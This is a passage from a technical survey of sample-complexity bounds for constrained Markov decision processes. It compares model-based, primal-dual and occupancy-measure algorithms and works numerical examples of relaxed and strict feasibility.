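In an ordinary problem, it is enough for some candidate u to give nearly the right values. In a constrained problem, the proof has to bound the reward and the constraint value separately. At λ = 1 in the one-state example, always playing risky and always playing safe both score 10 on the combined reward r + λc, but their constraint values are 0 and 10. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal for the combined reward without being safe, so the proof needs the altered model to produce exactly the same policy as the original one.

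It does so if the best action in every state is better than the second-best by a clear gap, because a small error in u then cannot change the choice. The argument fails if actions tie, which is a real concern because the loop pushes λ towards values where policies tie. The random numbers make an exact tie almost impossible. For a fixed λ, the gap is at least ωδ(1−γ)/(3SA²) with probability 1 − δ. The random numbers are also harmless, because with ω = ε(1−γ)/8 they change no policy's value by more than ε/8.

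This holds for one value of λ chosen in advance, whereas the loop chooses its values after seeing the samples. The grid is finite and does not depend on the samples, so the proof can establish the result for all its values at once, whichever ones the loop visits. Covering the whole grid makes the guaranteed gap smaller, but the sample bound depends only logarithmically on the gap.

In the problem with 1,000 states, the guaranteed gap is below 10⁻¹⁷. Double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish values around 10 that differ by so little, so the theorem's assumption of exact planning is strong. Typical gaps may be much larger.

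### Why earlier bounds grew with the square of S

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, had already studied the model-based approach for episodes of H steps. Their algorithm also queries every pair equally often, but it then puts a confidence interval around each estimated probability and searches for the best combination of a policy and a model within those intervals. They search over models because there may be no policy that meets the constraint in the empirical model, even if there is one in the real environment. With high probability the true model is among the candidates, so the search has a solution. Vaswani and colleagues can plan in the empirical model alone because they either loosen the threshold or tighten it by much less than ζ, so some policy still meets the constraint in that model.

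The joint search is still a linear program, but it has one unknown for every combination of state, action, next state and step, or S²AH in total. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, that is 100 million unknowns, compared with SAH, or 100,000, in the ordinary program for a known model.

The algorithm needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² samples, and a 2021 version for discounted problems needs on the order of S²A/((1−γ)³ε²). Both bounds are for relaxed feasibility and are larger than the bound of Vaswani and colleagues by a factor of S, which means a thousand times as many samples with 1,000 states. The episodic guarantee also holds only for ε below about (2/9)√(H/S), which is 0.022 for 1,000 states and 10 steps, while the guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ).

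The extra factor comes from requiring accurate estimates for every policy at once. If the values of the next states are fixed before the learner draws any samples, the errors in the estimated probabilities partly cancel in the expected value, because some probabilities are too high and others too low. But when the values can depend on the samples, the highest values might fall on exactly the states whose probabilities were overestimated, and the errors then add up. With S possible next states, the worst error is about √S times larger than with fixed values, and reducing it to the same level takes S times as many samples. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues accepted the larger sample requirement because the equations for the best policy in an ordinary MDP don't describe the best constrained policy.

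Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm solves a series of ordinary problems so that it needs accurate estimates only for a short list of policies: one for each grid value of λ, the truly best policy and the safest policy. Giving the whole empirical problem to a constrained solver, such as a linear-programming package, would be simpler, but their best bound for this still has the factor S². The solver's policy may randomize with probabilities that depend on all the samples together, so it may not be on the list. This is a limitation of the proof and doesn't show that linear programming needs more samples, a question they left for future work. A later framework by Liu, Yang and Vaswani reaches the same bounds as the 2022 algorithm without estimating a transition table.

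None of these bounds accounts for the samples a learner can save by ignoring unimportant states. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues compared their simulator algorithm with an online one on grid worlds of 9 and 25 squares. One kind of task limited the number of moves to the right, and the other had a bad square to avoid. The online algorithm came closer to the best reward and violated the constraint less, while using fewer samples. They think this is because it visited the important state-action pairs more often, whereas the simulator algorithm queried every pair equally, including those in squares that a good route never crosses. These problems are tiny, but they show that querying every pair equally can be wasteful when the environment is easier than the worst case.

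### Planning time and the stored mixture

The sample bounds leave out the T rounds of planning. The number of rounds follows from a short argument. In round t, the policy π_t is the best one for the reward r + λ_t c. Any policy that meets the threshold b′ therefore earns at most

λ_t (V_c(π_t) − b′)

more reward than π_t, with all values taken in the empirical model. The updates of λ keep the average of this quantity over all rounds below about U/((1−γ)√T). Comparing the loop with one that holds λ at U throughout gives a similar bound on how far the mixture misses the threshold.

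For relaxed feasibility, U is of order 1/(ε(1−γ)) and the error remaining after T rounds must be of order ε, so T is of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴). For strict feasibility, U is of order 1/(ζ(1−γ)), but the remaining error must be a fraction of Δ, so T is of order 1/((1−γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²). The table applies these formulas, without constants or logarithms, to 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and ζ = 2.

| | Relaxed | Strict |
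|---|---|---|
| Samples per state-action pair | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Largest possible model (entries) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Planning rounds | 10,000 | 62,500 |
| Mixture, storing every policy (numbers) | 10 million | 62.5 million |

The mixture can thus take as much memory as the model, or more. One planning call in a full table takes on the order of 100 million multiplications, so 10,000 rounds take about 10¹² multiplications, which is 17 minutes at a billion per second. With the constants from the proof, the relaxed version needs about 52 million rounds, which would take two months if each round made a new planning call.

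The learner can easily avoid some of this storage and planning. Each grid value of λ has only one best policy, so rounds that use the same value repeat the same policy. The relaxed grid has a spacing of order (1−γ)²ε² and therefore on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε³) points, or 1,000 here. If the learner stores each policy the first time it occurs and then only counts repeats, it needs at most about 1,000 policies and 1,000 planning calls, and the planning takes under two minutes. To save more memory, it could store only the values of λ and their counts, keep the model, and recompute a policy whenever the random pick selects it. If it will use only one draw from the mixture, it can pick the round number before starting and keep only that round's policy.

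### Bisection instead of many small steps

When there is only one constraint, finding λ by bisection avoids most of the planning. Vaswani and colleagues note that other update rules can replace gradient descent if they keep the average error small enough. This condition does not directly apply to bisection, which weights the policies differently, but a short separate argument justifies it.

As λ rises, the constraint value of the best policy for r + λc never falls, because the constraint signal counts for more. The learner can therefore search as follows:

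1. Plan with λ = 0. If the resulting policy meets b′, return it.
2. Plan with λ = U. Since U is larger than λ*, this policy meets b′.
3. Plan at the midpoint of the interval. If the policy meets b′, make the midpoint the new upper end, and otherwise make it the new lower end. Repeat until the interval has width w.
4. Mix the policies from the two ends so that their average constraint value in the empirical model is exactly b′.

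Suppose the upper policy exceeds b′ by x and the lower one falls short by y. The mixture picks the upper policy with probability y/(x + y). The inequality from the previous argument applies to both policies, and averaging it shows that the mixture's reward is within

w × xy/(x + y) ≤ w / (4(1−γ))

of the best in the empirical model. The last step holds because x + y is at most 1/(1−γ). Each planning call halves w, so the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

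For relaxed feasibility, an interval of width w = ε(1−γ) is narrow enough. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and the paper's cap of U = 64, reaching that width takes ten halvings, or 12 planning calls including the two endpoints. The strict version takes 19 calls at ζ = 2, even if it has to be as accurate as the original loop. Planning for relaxed feasibility takes about a second, and storing the mixture takes 2,000 numbers. The original loop takes 17 minutes and stores 10 million numbers, or under two minutes and 1 million numbers if it reuses stored policies.

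The sample bounds should still hold after this change. The midpoints come from a grid that the learner can fix before drawing any samples, so the argument about random numbers and gaps covers both final policies. The mixing probability depends on the samples, but the mixture's estimation error can't exceed the larger of the two policies' errors. The rest of the proof uses only the mixture's reward and constraint value in the empirical model, and bisection controls both.

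In the one-state example, the policies for λ = 0 and λ = U are enough. The agent always plays risky at λ = 0 and always plays safe at λ = U, and choosing the safe policy with probability 0.8 gives the optimum. However, mixing two policies instead of many doesn't make a single run any safer.

The learner could use its empirical model to merge the two policies into one by averaging their occupancy measures. The merged policy would have the same estimated values as the mixture, but its true values could differ from the mixture's. The proof doesn't apply to the merged policy, since it isn't the unique best response to any value on the grid.

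Bisection also relies on the stored model for its comparisons, because the learner can compute a policy's constraint value exactly in the model by solving linear equations. With only noisy estimates from sample runs, one wrong comparison could permanently discard the half of the interval that contains λ*. Gradient steps are slower, but later rounds can correct an early mistake.

### Several constraints

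Many applications have more than one limit. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues mention communication networks, where every link has a capacity and every flow has a permitted delay. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended the algorithm to d constraints. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and each round plans for the reward plus the weighted sum of all the constraint signals. The margin ζ now comes from the policy that clears all the thresholds at once by the largest amount. The sample bounds become

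- dSA / ((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility,
- d³SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility.

The factor d in the relaxed bound comes from the grid. If each of the d multipliers can take m values, the proof has to cover m^d combinations. The logarithm of m^d is d times the logarithm of m.

In the strict proof, the other factor of d² comes from the threshold shift. Buckley and colleagues divide Δ by d to allow for d constraints, each of which reduces the reward when its threshold rises. Estimates must then be d times as accurate, which takes d² times as many samples. This division looks unnecessary. The reward lost by raising all the thresholds depends on the sum of the multipliers, and the proof of one of their lemmas bounds that sum by 2(1+ω)/(ζ(1−γ)), however many constraints there are. The same Δ as for one constraint should be enough, which would reduce d³ to d. Buckley and colleagues suspect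 that d³ can be improved, because an earlier algorithm by Bai and co-authors has a strict bound that grows only with d, though with a higher power of the horizon.

Planning also takes more computation. The number of rounds grows with d² for relaxed feasibility and d⁴ for strict feasibility, so five constraints multiply it by 25 and 625, respectively. Without the division by d, the number of rounds for strict feasibility would also grow with d². Bisection doesn't extend directly to several multipliers, because a policy may meet one threshold and miss another, making it unclear which part of the search space to discard. Cutting-plane methods, which remove part of a many-dimensional region after each query, would be the natural replacement.

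The older approach has an advantage when there are many constraints. The bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of d, because their estimates already hold for every policy and each new constraint adds one more quantity to check. For relaxed feasibility, the newer bound therefore has roughly a factor of d where the older one has a factor of S. With 1,000 states and five constraints, the newer bound is far smaller, and the older one would be smaller only with thousands of constraints. Buckley and colleagues hope to reduce the dependence of their relaxed bound to a logarithm of d as well.

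## Why meeting the constraint exactly takes more samples

Vaswani and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method with a simulator needs SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) queries to meet the constraint exactly, up to logarithmic factors, whatever it stores and however long it computes. The model-based algorithm's strict bound matches this, so it doesn't come from a weakness of planning in an empirical model. The extra samples are necessary because a small error in the constraint value can lead to a large loss of reward.

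### The price of a margin

One example is a problem with one state, γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 8. The risky action has reward 1 and constraint signal 0.8 at every step, so always taking it gives a discounted total reward of 10 and meets the threshold exactly. The safe action has reward 0 and signal 0.85. Always taking it gives a total signal of 8.5, which is 0.5 above the threshold, so ζ = 0.5. The best policy always takes the risky action.

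Now raise the threshold by Δ. The policy has to play safe with probability Δ/ζ, and its reward falls by

Δ / (ζ(1−γ)).

Raising the threshold by 0.05 therefore lowers the reward by 1. This rate, 20 units of reward per unit of margin, is the optimal multiplier λ*, and it is the highest possible for this ζ and γ.

In this tiny problem the learner can compute both constraint values because it knows the signals. In a larger problem they also depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose the data leave two possibilities for the risky policy's constraint value, 8 and 7.9, and the learner has to return a policy that is acceptable either way. If the value is 7.9, the policy must play safe with probability at least 1/6. But if the value is 8, that policy earns only 8.3 instead of 10, which is too little for ε = 1. The learner therefore needs more data, until the remaining uncertainty is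 about ε(1−γ)ζ = 0.05. Under relaxed feasibility with the same ε, it could play risky, because a shortfall of 0.1 is within the tolerance.

Replacing ε with ε(1−γ)ζ in the ordinary bound reproduces the strict bound. Ignoring constants, the strict bound in the example is 400,000 queries per state-action pair, compared with 1,000 under relaxed feasibility.

Meeting the threshold exactly takes far fewer queries if the learner doesn't also have to keep almost all of the reward. A learner that ignores the reward and maximises the constraint signal to within ζ finds a policy that meets the threshold with about 4,000 queries per pair.

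### Problems that are hard to tell apart

The substitution suggests the right formula but doesn't rule out a learner that needs fewer samples. To rule one out, Vaswani and colleagues constructed a reference problem and SA alternatives, each differing from the reference in a single transition probability.

In all of them, the agent first travels through a branching tree to one of S + 1 stations. There it can either take a safe exit, which earns no reward and gives a total signal of b + ζ, or start a machine. The machine earns 1 per step and keeps running with a fixed probability, like the one used to explain the cube in the ordinary bound. It also produces constraint signal, but the total falls short of the threshold by an amount of order ζ. The best policy goes to the station with the most reliable machine and randomizes between that machine and the safe exit.

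Station 0 has a machine with one setting, and the machines at the other S stations have A settings each. In the reference problem, the machine at station 0 is slightly more reliable than all the others. In each alternative problem, one setting at another station is slightly more reliable than the machine at station 0.

A more reliable machine raises the reward because it gives more each time it runs, and the policy can run it more often because it misses the threshold by less. Suppose γ = 0.9, b = 5 and ζ = 0.5, and ignore the discounting during travel. If a machine has a total reward of 5 and a total signal of 4.5, the policy can run it half the time, for a reward of 2.5. If another machine has a total reward of 5.1 and a total signal of 4.59, the policy can run it 55% of the time, for a reward of 2.8. Overlooking the better machine therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, although the machines'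 own rewards differ by only 0.1. If ζ and the first machine's shortfall are both 0.05, a difference of 0.01 between the machines' own rewards changes the best reward by 0.25.

The proof then shows that a learner has to test every setting many times:

1. On the reference problem, a learner that meets the strict guarantee must return a policy that relies mainly on station 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted failure probability.
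2. On each alternative, it may return such a policy with probability less than δ, because overlooking the better setting costs more than ε.
3. The reference and an alternative give differently distributed answers only to queries about one setting. Suppose that on the reference problem the learner queries this setting fewer than about log(1/δ)/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) times on average. Its data would then be nearly as plausible under the alternative, and it would wrongly rely on station 0 there with probability at least 3δ.
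4. This contradicts step 2, so the learner must query each of the SA settings at least that often.

In the example with ζ = 0.5, the two machines keep running with probabilities of about 0.889 and 0.893. It takes about 5,200 queries just to reduce the noise in one estimate to the size of that difference.

The argument depends only on the number of queries, so it also applies to learners that have unlimited memory and learners that choose each query based on earlier answers. Liu, Li and Yang point out that it also applies to online access, since a simulator can reproduce any online run.

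The theorem applies only when γ is close enough to 1 and ε and δ are small enough. The discount factor γ must be above 1 − 1/log S, or about 0.86 for 1,000 states, and may need to be much closer to 1. Crossing the tree takes about log S steps, and a lower γ would leave little reward to earn at the end. The theorem doesn't give numerical limits for γ, ε and δ, so the 400,000 queries above illustrate how the requirement grows and are not a proven minimum.

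### Easier problems and unsafe learning

The bound describes the worst case, in which each unit of margin reduces the reward by as much as ζ and γ allow. Many problems are easier. In the earlier one-state example with ζ = 2, a unit of margin reduced the reward by 1, while the limit was 5. If the policy with the highest reward clears the threshold comfortably, adding a small margin doesn't reduce the reward at all, so a small error in the constraint value does no harm.

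The dependence on ε can also be milder for a particular problem. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) proves a bound that grows as 1/ε, up to logarithms, instead of 1/ε². The bound allows a violation of up to ε, so it doesn't contradict the strict lower bound. The proof uses the fact that some optimal solution of the linear program lies at a corner of the feasible region. The learner first identifies the state-action pairs and constraints that define that corner, then solves a set of linear equations with increasingly accurate estimates. The bound is inversely proportional to a gap between the best corner and the others, so it is most useful when that gap is large.

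When the best policy randomizes, this faster rate can hold only on average over runs. With n samples per pair, an estimated constraint value is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n, and so is the mixing probability computed from it. Jiang and Ye's algorithm tracks how much of each limit its samples have used and adjusts later solutions to compensate, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. This cancellation is little help to someone who deploys the policy from a single run and needs that policy to meet the threshold.

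The bound also grows much faster with the other quantities. Without constraints, it is of order S⁴A/((1−γ)⁴ε) divided by the gap. For 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, this is smaller than the ordinary worst-case formula only when ε is less than 10⁻¹⁰ times the gap, ignoring logarithms.

The strict lower bound also concerns only the returned policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) considers a learner that must use a safe policy in every episode and starts with a baseline policy known to be safe by a margin d. Over T episodes, its lower bound on the total lost reward has one term of order √T/ζ and another of order 1/(dζ). Setting the first term's average per episode equal to ε gives T = 1/(ζ²ε²), the same dependence on ζ and ε as in the simulator bound. The second term has no counterpart in the simulator bound, and it grows as d shrinks because a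 baseline that barely meets the constraint leaves the learner little room to try other policies.

### Long-run averages

For a system that runs indefinitely, it may be better to maximize the average reward per step than a discounted sum, and to constrain the average signal per step. The values, ε, and ζ are then all on a scale from 0 to 1, and two properties of the environment replace the horizon.

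The bias span, W, is the largest difference in expected total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. Suppose a machine switches between working, with reward 1, and broken, with reward 0, and the chance of a switch is 1% at each step. Its long-run average reward is 0.5 from either start, but it collects 50 more in total if it starts out working, so W is 50. The transient time, B, is the longest expected time before the agent settles into a set of states that it never leaves.

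Zurek and Chen (2024) proved in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* that SA(B+W)/ε² queries are sufficient and necessary for ordinary average-reward problems, up to logarithmic factors. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) added a constraint in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*. The table compares their bounds with the discounted ones, after dividing the discounted ε and ζ by the horizon so that they are also per step.

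| | Discounted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | SA/((1−γ)ε²) | SA(B+W)/ε² |
| Strict | SA/((1−γ)ζ²ε²) | SA(B+W)/(ζ²ε²) |

In both settings, meeting the constraint exactly takes 1/ζ² times as many samples, where ζ is the margin per step. In the one-state example at the start of this section, the margin per step is 0.05, so the factor is again 400.

One of Wei and colleagues' hard examples has six states that matter and a threshold of 0.5. With ζ = 0.25, the agent can settle in a safe state with reward 0 and signal 0.75, or in an ordinary state with reward 0.5 and signal 0.25. It can also gamble, and after waiting B steps on average, it reaches either a state with reward 1 or one with reward 0. In the reference problem, every gamble wins with probability 0.4875, and the best policy splits its runs evenly between the safe and ordinary states, for an average reward of 0.25. In an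 alternative problem, one gamble wins with probability 0.5125, and using it raises the best average reward by about 0.006.

With ζ = 0.025, the probabilities become 0.49875 and 0.50125. Finding the better gamble still adds about 0.006, but the probabilities are ten times closer together, so telling the gambles apart takes a hundred times as many queries. This accounts for the factor 1/ζ². The factor B appears because only one query in B shows how a gamble ends.

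The upper and lower bounds match less completely than in the discounted case. The upper bounds assume a limit on how much the values of next states vary under every policy. They also use the largest bias span of any deterministic policy, for either signal, while Zurek and Chen need only the span of the best policy. In the strict lower bound, the part that involves W holds for learners that choose their queries adaptively, but the part that involves B holds only for learners that query every pair equally often. The remaining S − 6 states in the gambling example are unreachable, so the factor S comes entirely from the requirement to query every pair equally often. A learner free to ignore those states could use far fewer queries.

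The policy returned in these results is again a mixture. In the gambling example with ζ = 0.25, the best mixture for the reference problem meets the threshold of 0.5 exactly, but half of its runs settle permanently in a state where the signal is 0.25.

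## Learning from simulator queries without storing a model

A learner can avoid storing a transition table by using each simulator response to update a few small arrays and then discarding the response. The first constrained methods of this kind used the simulator mainly to evaluate the current policy.

### How early methods used the simulator

In 2020, Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a method called NPG-PD. It is a primal-dual loop, but each round only improves the policy by one step instead of solving an ordinary problem completely. If the policy is a table of probabilities, the step multiplies each π(a|s) by

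exp( η A(s, a) / (1−γ) )

and rescales the probabilities in each state so that they sum to 1. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra amount of the combined reward r + λc that the agent collects if it takes action a first and then follows π, compared with following π from the start.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the learner knows the advantages exactly, on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds are enough for relaxed feasibility, regardless of the number of states. The number of states does matter when the learner must estimate an advantage for every state-action pair. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, count SA/(1−γ) samples per round, which corresponds to one run of average length 1/(1−γ) from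 each pair. The simulator must therefore be able to start a run from any state and action.

Multiplying the two numbers gives SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples, which may be too low because a single run gives a very noisy estimate. The extended analysis by Ding and colleagues requires on the order of 1/ε² runs in each of 1/ε² rounds, or 1/ε⁴ runs in total.

CRPO, by Xu, Liang and Lan, uses no multiplier. It improves the reward when the policy meets the constraint to within a tolerance, and otherwise it improves the constraint signal. In every round it uses simulator samples to evaluate the current policy and decide which of the two to improve. Bai and colleagues give its total number of samples as SA/((1−γ)⁷ε⁴). A method by Chen, Dong and Wang needs a table of estimated action values in every round. Its published bound, 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), leaves out the samples needed to estimate this table, so it doesn't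 show how the total grows with S and A.

All three methods guarantee only relaxed feasibility. Wei, Liu and Ying's Triple-Q had already achieved zero constraint violation without a simulator, but its sample bound grows as 1/ε⁵. Bai and colleagues aimed for zero violation with a bound that grows as 1/ε².

### One query per update

The conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm (CSPDA) works on the linear program for the occupancy measure q(s, a) and updates its estimate of q after every query, without evaluating policies.

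To simplify the constraint, let g(s, a) = c(s, a) − (1−γ)b, the amount by which a step's signal exceeds the required average. The constraint is then that the average of g under q must be at least 0. In the one-state example with b = 8, the safe action has g = 0.2 and the risky action has g = −0.8, so taking the safe action 80% of the time makes the average exactly 0.

The algorithm puts a multiplier λ on the constraint and a further multiplier v(s) on the flow equation of each state s. In the resulting Lagrangian, each pair has the score

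r(s, a) + λ g(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s).

The transition probabilities appear only in the average of v over the next states. One next state from the simulator therefore gives a correct estimate on average, namely Z = r(s, a) + λ g(s, a) + γ v(s′) − v(s). The algorithm is as follows:

1. Start with q(s, a) = 1/(SA) for every pair.
2. Mix the current q with a uniform distribution to get w(s, a) = (1−μ) q(s, a) + μ/(SA), where μ is a fixed number below 1/2. Draw a pair from w and query the simulator for one next state s′. Also draw a starting state s₀.
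3. Add α (κ − g(s, a) q(s, a)/w(s, a)) to λ, where α is a step size and κ is a small safety margin.
4. Raise v(s) by α q(s, a)/w(s, a), lower v(s′) by γ times that amount, and lower v(s₀) by α(1−γ).
5. Multiply q(s, a) by exp( β (Z − M)/w(s, a) ), where β is another step size and M is a constant, and rescale q so that it sums to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been T queries, and average all the q's. In each state, the final policy takes each action in proportion to its average q.

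The algorithm also keeps λ and every v(s) within fixed limits, which depend on how much room the constraint leaves.

The multipliers v(s) push q towards a valid occupancy measure. Suppose q currently puts 30% of the time in a state s, but the flows into s add up to only 20%. Then v(s) rises by 0.1α per query on average. This lowers the scores of actions in s and raises the scores of actions that lead to it, so the mismatch shrinks. Similarly, λ rises when the average of g is below κ.

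Step 5 divides by w because the algorithm queries some pairs much less often than others. A pair with a tenth of the probability gets updates ten times as large, so on average every pair's weight changes at a rate set by its score. But this also means a single update for a rare pair can be very large. The constant M is large enough to keep the exponent negative, so one lucky draw can't greatly increase a rare pair's weight. Each query shrinks the queried pair's weight, but good pairs' weights shrink less. On average, M doesn't change the pairs' relative weights, because the rescaling cancels it.

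The earlier primal-dual methods return mixtures of policies, but CSPDA learns an occupancy measure directly, so it can average its estimates and return a single policy stored as SA numbers. In the one-state example, that policy would choose an action by coin toss at every step instead of using one action for the whole run.

### Why the queries have to be arbitrary

The state in each queried pair doesn't have to be the next state that the previous query returned. An agent in the real environment can't jump between states this way, and it couldn't easily produce the same distribution of pairs by acting. While the algorithm is learning, q usually violates the flow equations, so it may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. Even for a valid q, the agent would have to restart and run the policy for about 1/(1−γ) steps to obtain one independent draw. The uniform part of w also includes pairs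 that the agent might almost never reach.

The uniform part keeps every pair's probability at μ/(SA) or more, so the algorithm never stops checking a pair because of unlucky early samples. The other part keeps the updates of λ and v small, because w is at least (1−μ)q and the ratio q/w is therefore always below 2. If the algorithm drew all pairs uniformly, the ratio could reach SA, or 10,000 in the problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

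Drawing mostly from q also concentrates the queries on pairs that a good policy would use often. This might avoid some of the waste that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues saw when they queried every pair equally, but the worst-case bound doesn't show this because it still contains the factor SA.

### How the margin removes the violation

Bai and colleagues measure all values per step, so rewards and ε run from 0 to 1. On this scale the Slater constant is z = (1−γ)ζ. After T queries, their proof bounds three expected errors of the averaged q in terms of one number L, which shrinks as 1/√T:

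- Its reward is at most L below the best for the tightened constraint.
- Its average g is at most zL below κ.
- Its errors in the flow equations add up to at most (1−γ)zL.

The margin κ is set to 2zL. The second error reduces the average g by at most half of this margin, leaving at least zL. The third error arises because q satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so the policy computed from it has a slightly different occupancy measure. Each flow error carries over to later steps and can grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ). The policy's true average g can therefore be up to zL lower, which still leaves at least 0, as the original constraint requires.

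The margin reduces the reward by at most κ/z = 2L, and the other errors bring the total loss to at most 4L. In the one-state example with ζ = 2 and ε = 0.5, L is 0.0125 and κ is 0.005 per step. Over the whole horizon the margin is 0.05, so the algorithm uses a threshold of 8.05 instead of 8.

### Three exponents for one bound

For one constraint, the theorem requires on the order of

SA / ((1−γ)² z² ε²)

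queries, up to a logarithm, with ε and z both per step. With several constraints, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of constraints. To compare this with the other bounds, one has to replace ε with (1−γ)ε and z with (1−γ)ζ. Each replacement adds two powers of the horizon, and the result is

SA / ((1−γ)⁶ ζ² ε²).

In their comparison with other methods, Bai and colleagues report an exponent of 4 because they convert only ε and leave out the Slater constant. Vaswani and colleagues derive the exponent of 6 and point out that it is one power worse than their model-based bound. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and ζ = 2, the formulas without constant factors give 250,000 queries per pair for CSPDA and 25,000 for the model-based algorithm.

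CSPDA's extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the algorithm it extends, Wang's method for MDPs without constraints. That method needs SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) queries, while the best possible exponent on 1/(1−γ) is 3. Strict feasibility requires replacing ε with ε(1−γ)ζ, which raises the exponent from 4 to 6, just as it raises 3 to 5. Bai and colleagues' proof bounds each update by its largest possible size. Sidford and colleagues removed a similar loss in the unconstrained problem by using variances instead of ranges, so a sharper analysis might also help here.

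The theorem for CSPDA requires the same order of queries even with κ = 0, when it allows a violation of up to ε. This is partly because the limits on λ and v grow as the Slater constant shrinks, whether or not the learner tightens the constraint. In this example, the model-based algorithm needs only 1,000 queries per pair for relaxed feasibility, 250 times fewer.

The constants are also worse. Adding up the terms in the proof gives a factor of about 1,000 in L, and the number of queries depends on L squared. For the same problem, the theorem then requires roughly 40 trillion queries per pair. A similar count for the strict model-based algorithm gives about 350 billion. The gap between the proven guarantees is therefore closer to a factor of 100 than 10.

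### A guarantee on average over runs

CSPDA also has a weaker type of guarantee. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy that meets the constraint with high probability. Bai and colleagues prove only that the returned policy's constraint value, averaged over the randomness of the whole learning process, is at least the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8, and half of all training runs return a policy with a value of 8.4 while the other half return one with 7.6. The average is 8, so there is zero violation under the theorem, but someone who trains once and deploys the result could have a policy that always stays below the threshold.

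With a larger margin κ, the intermediate bounds in the proof can give a stronger guarantee that limits the probability that a run violates the constraint. The expected shortfall below κ and the expected error from reading off the policy are each at most zL, so their expected sum is at most 2zL. By Markov's inequality, the probability that they use up the whole margin is at most 2zL/κ. With κ = 2zL this bound is 1, so it doesn't limit how many runs violate the constraint. Making κ 20 times larger lowers the bound to 5%, but raises the loss of reward from 4L to 42L. Bringing the loss back down to 4L takes about 110 times as many queries.

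Testing the returned policy takes far fewer queries than learning it. In the problem with 1,000 states, 40,000 simulated runs of about ten steps each would estimate the policy's constraint value with a standard error of about 0.05. Those runs use about 400,000 queries, while the formula for learning gives 2.5 billion even without constants. A user could therefore train several times, test each policy and keep one that clearly meets the threshold, though the theorem doesn't give the number of attempts needed.

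### Memory and work per query

The memory figures here are derived from CSPDA's update rules, not measured. The algorithm stores SA numbers for q, another SA for the running average of q, S for v, and one multiplier per constraint. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about 21,000 numbers, compared with up to 10 million for a transition table.

A direct implementation is slow because rescaling and averaging q both go through all 10,000 entries after every query. At a billion operations per second, 2.5 billion queries would take at least seven hours.

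Only one entry of q changes before the rescaling, so most of this work is unnecessary. The program can store unscaled weights in a binary tree in which each node holds the sum of the weights below it. Drawing a pair or changing a weight takes about 14 steps, since 10,000 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴. The program can also update the average one entry at a time. It keeps a running sum R of 1/W, where W is the total weight after each query. Whenever an entry's weight changes from x to y, the program adds (x − y) times the current R to a correction for that entry. At the end, it computes the entry's average by multiplying the last weight by the final R, adding the correction, and dividing the result by T.

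The tree adds about 10,000 numbers, and processing each query now takes perhaps 50 operations. All 2.5 billion updates would take about two minutes. If the simulator takes a microsecond per query, running it takes about 42 minutes, so speeding up the simulator would save more time than speeding up the learner.

### The queue experiment

Bai and colleagues tested CSPDA on a queue with one server and room for five customers, so it has six states. In each time slot, the agent chooses the probability of finishing a service (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8) and the probability that a new customer arrives (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7). The reward is 5 minus the number of customers waiting. One constraint keeps the average service probability at 0.3 or below, and the other requires the agent to let in enough customers. Together they prevent the agent from keeping the queue short by always serving as fast as possible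 or turning away too many customers.

They ran the algorithm 200 times for 100,000 iterations each with κ = 0, and again with κ above 0. With the positive margin, the average values of both constraints ended above 0, as required, and the average reward was about the same as without it.

This supports the idea that a small margin can remove the violation with little loss of reward, but it's a weak test of the theorem. The discount factor is 0.5, so the effective horizon is only two steps, and the experiment can't show how the method performs over long horizons. The plots show averages over runs, not how many of the 200 policies violated a constraint.

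The margin κ was also much smaller than the theorem requires. For this problem, the proof gives a value of about 750 for the constant in the formula for κ, but the experiment used 0.02, which makes κ about 0.007 per step. With the constant from the proof, the theorem would apply only after several hundred billion queries. The theorem also assumes constraint signals between −1 and 1, while the signal for the service constraint goes down to −5. The good result at 100,000 queries suggests that the proof's requirements are much stricter than necessary for small problems like this one.

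### Policies with parameters

CSPDA needs an entry for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the states are camera images or continuous positions. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of margin to policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural network weights. Their method, C-NPG-PDA, is a version of NPG-PD with a tightened constraint.

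In each round, the learner samples states and actions from the current policy's own visits. It estimates their advantages from runs of random length and fits a linear function to them, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. It then uses further runs from starting states to estimate the constraint value and updates the multiplier. With one constraint, the total number of runs is of order

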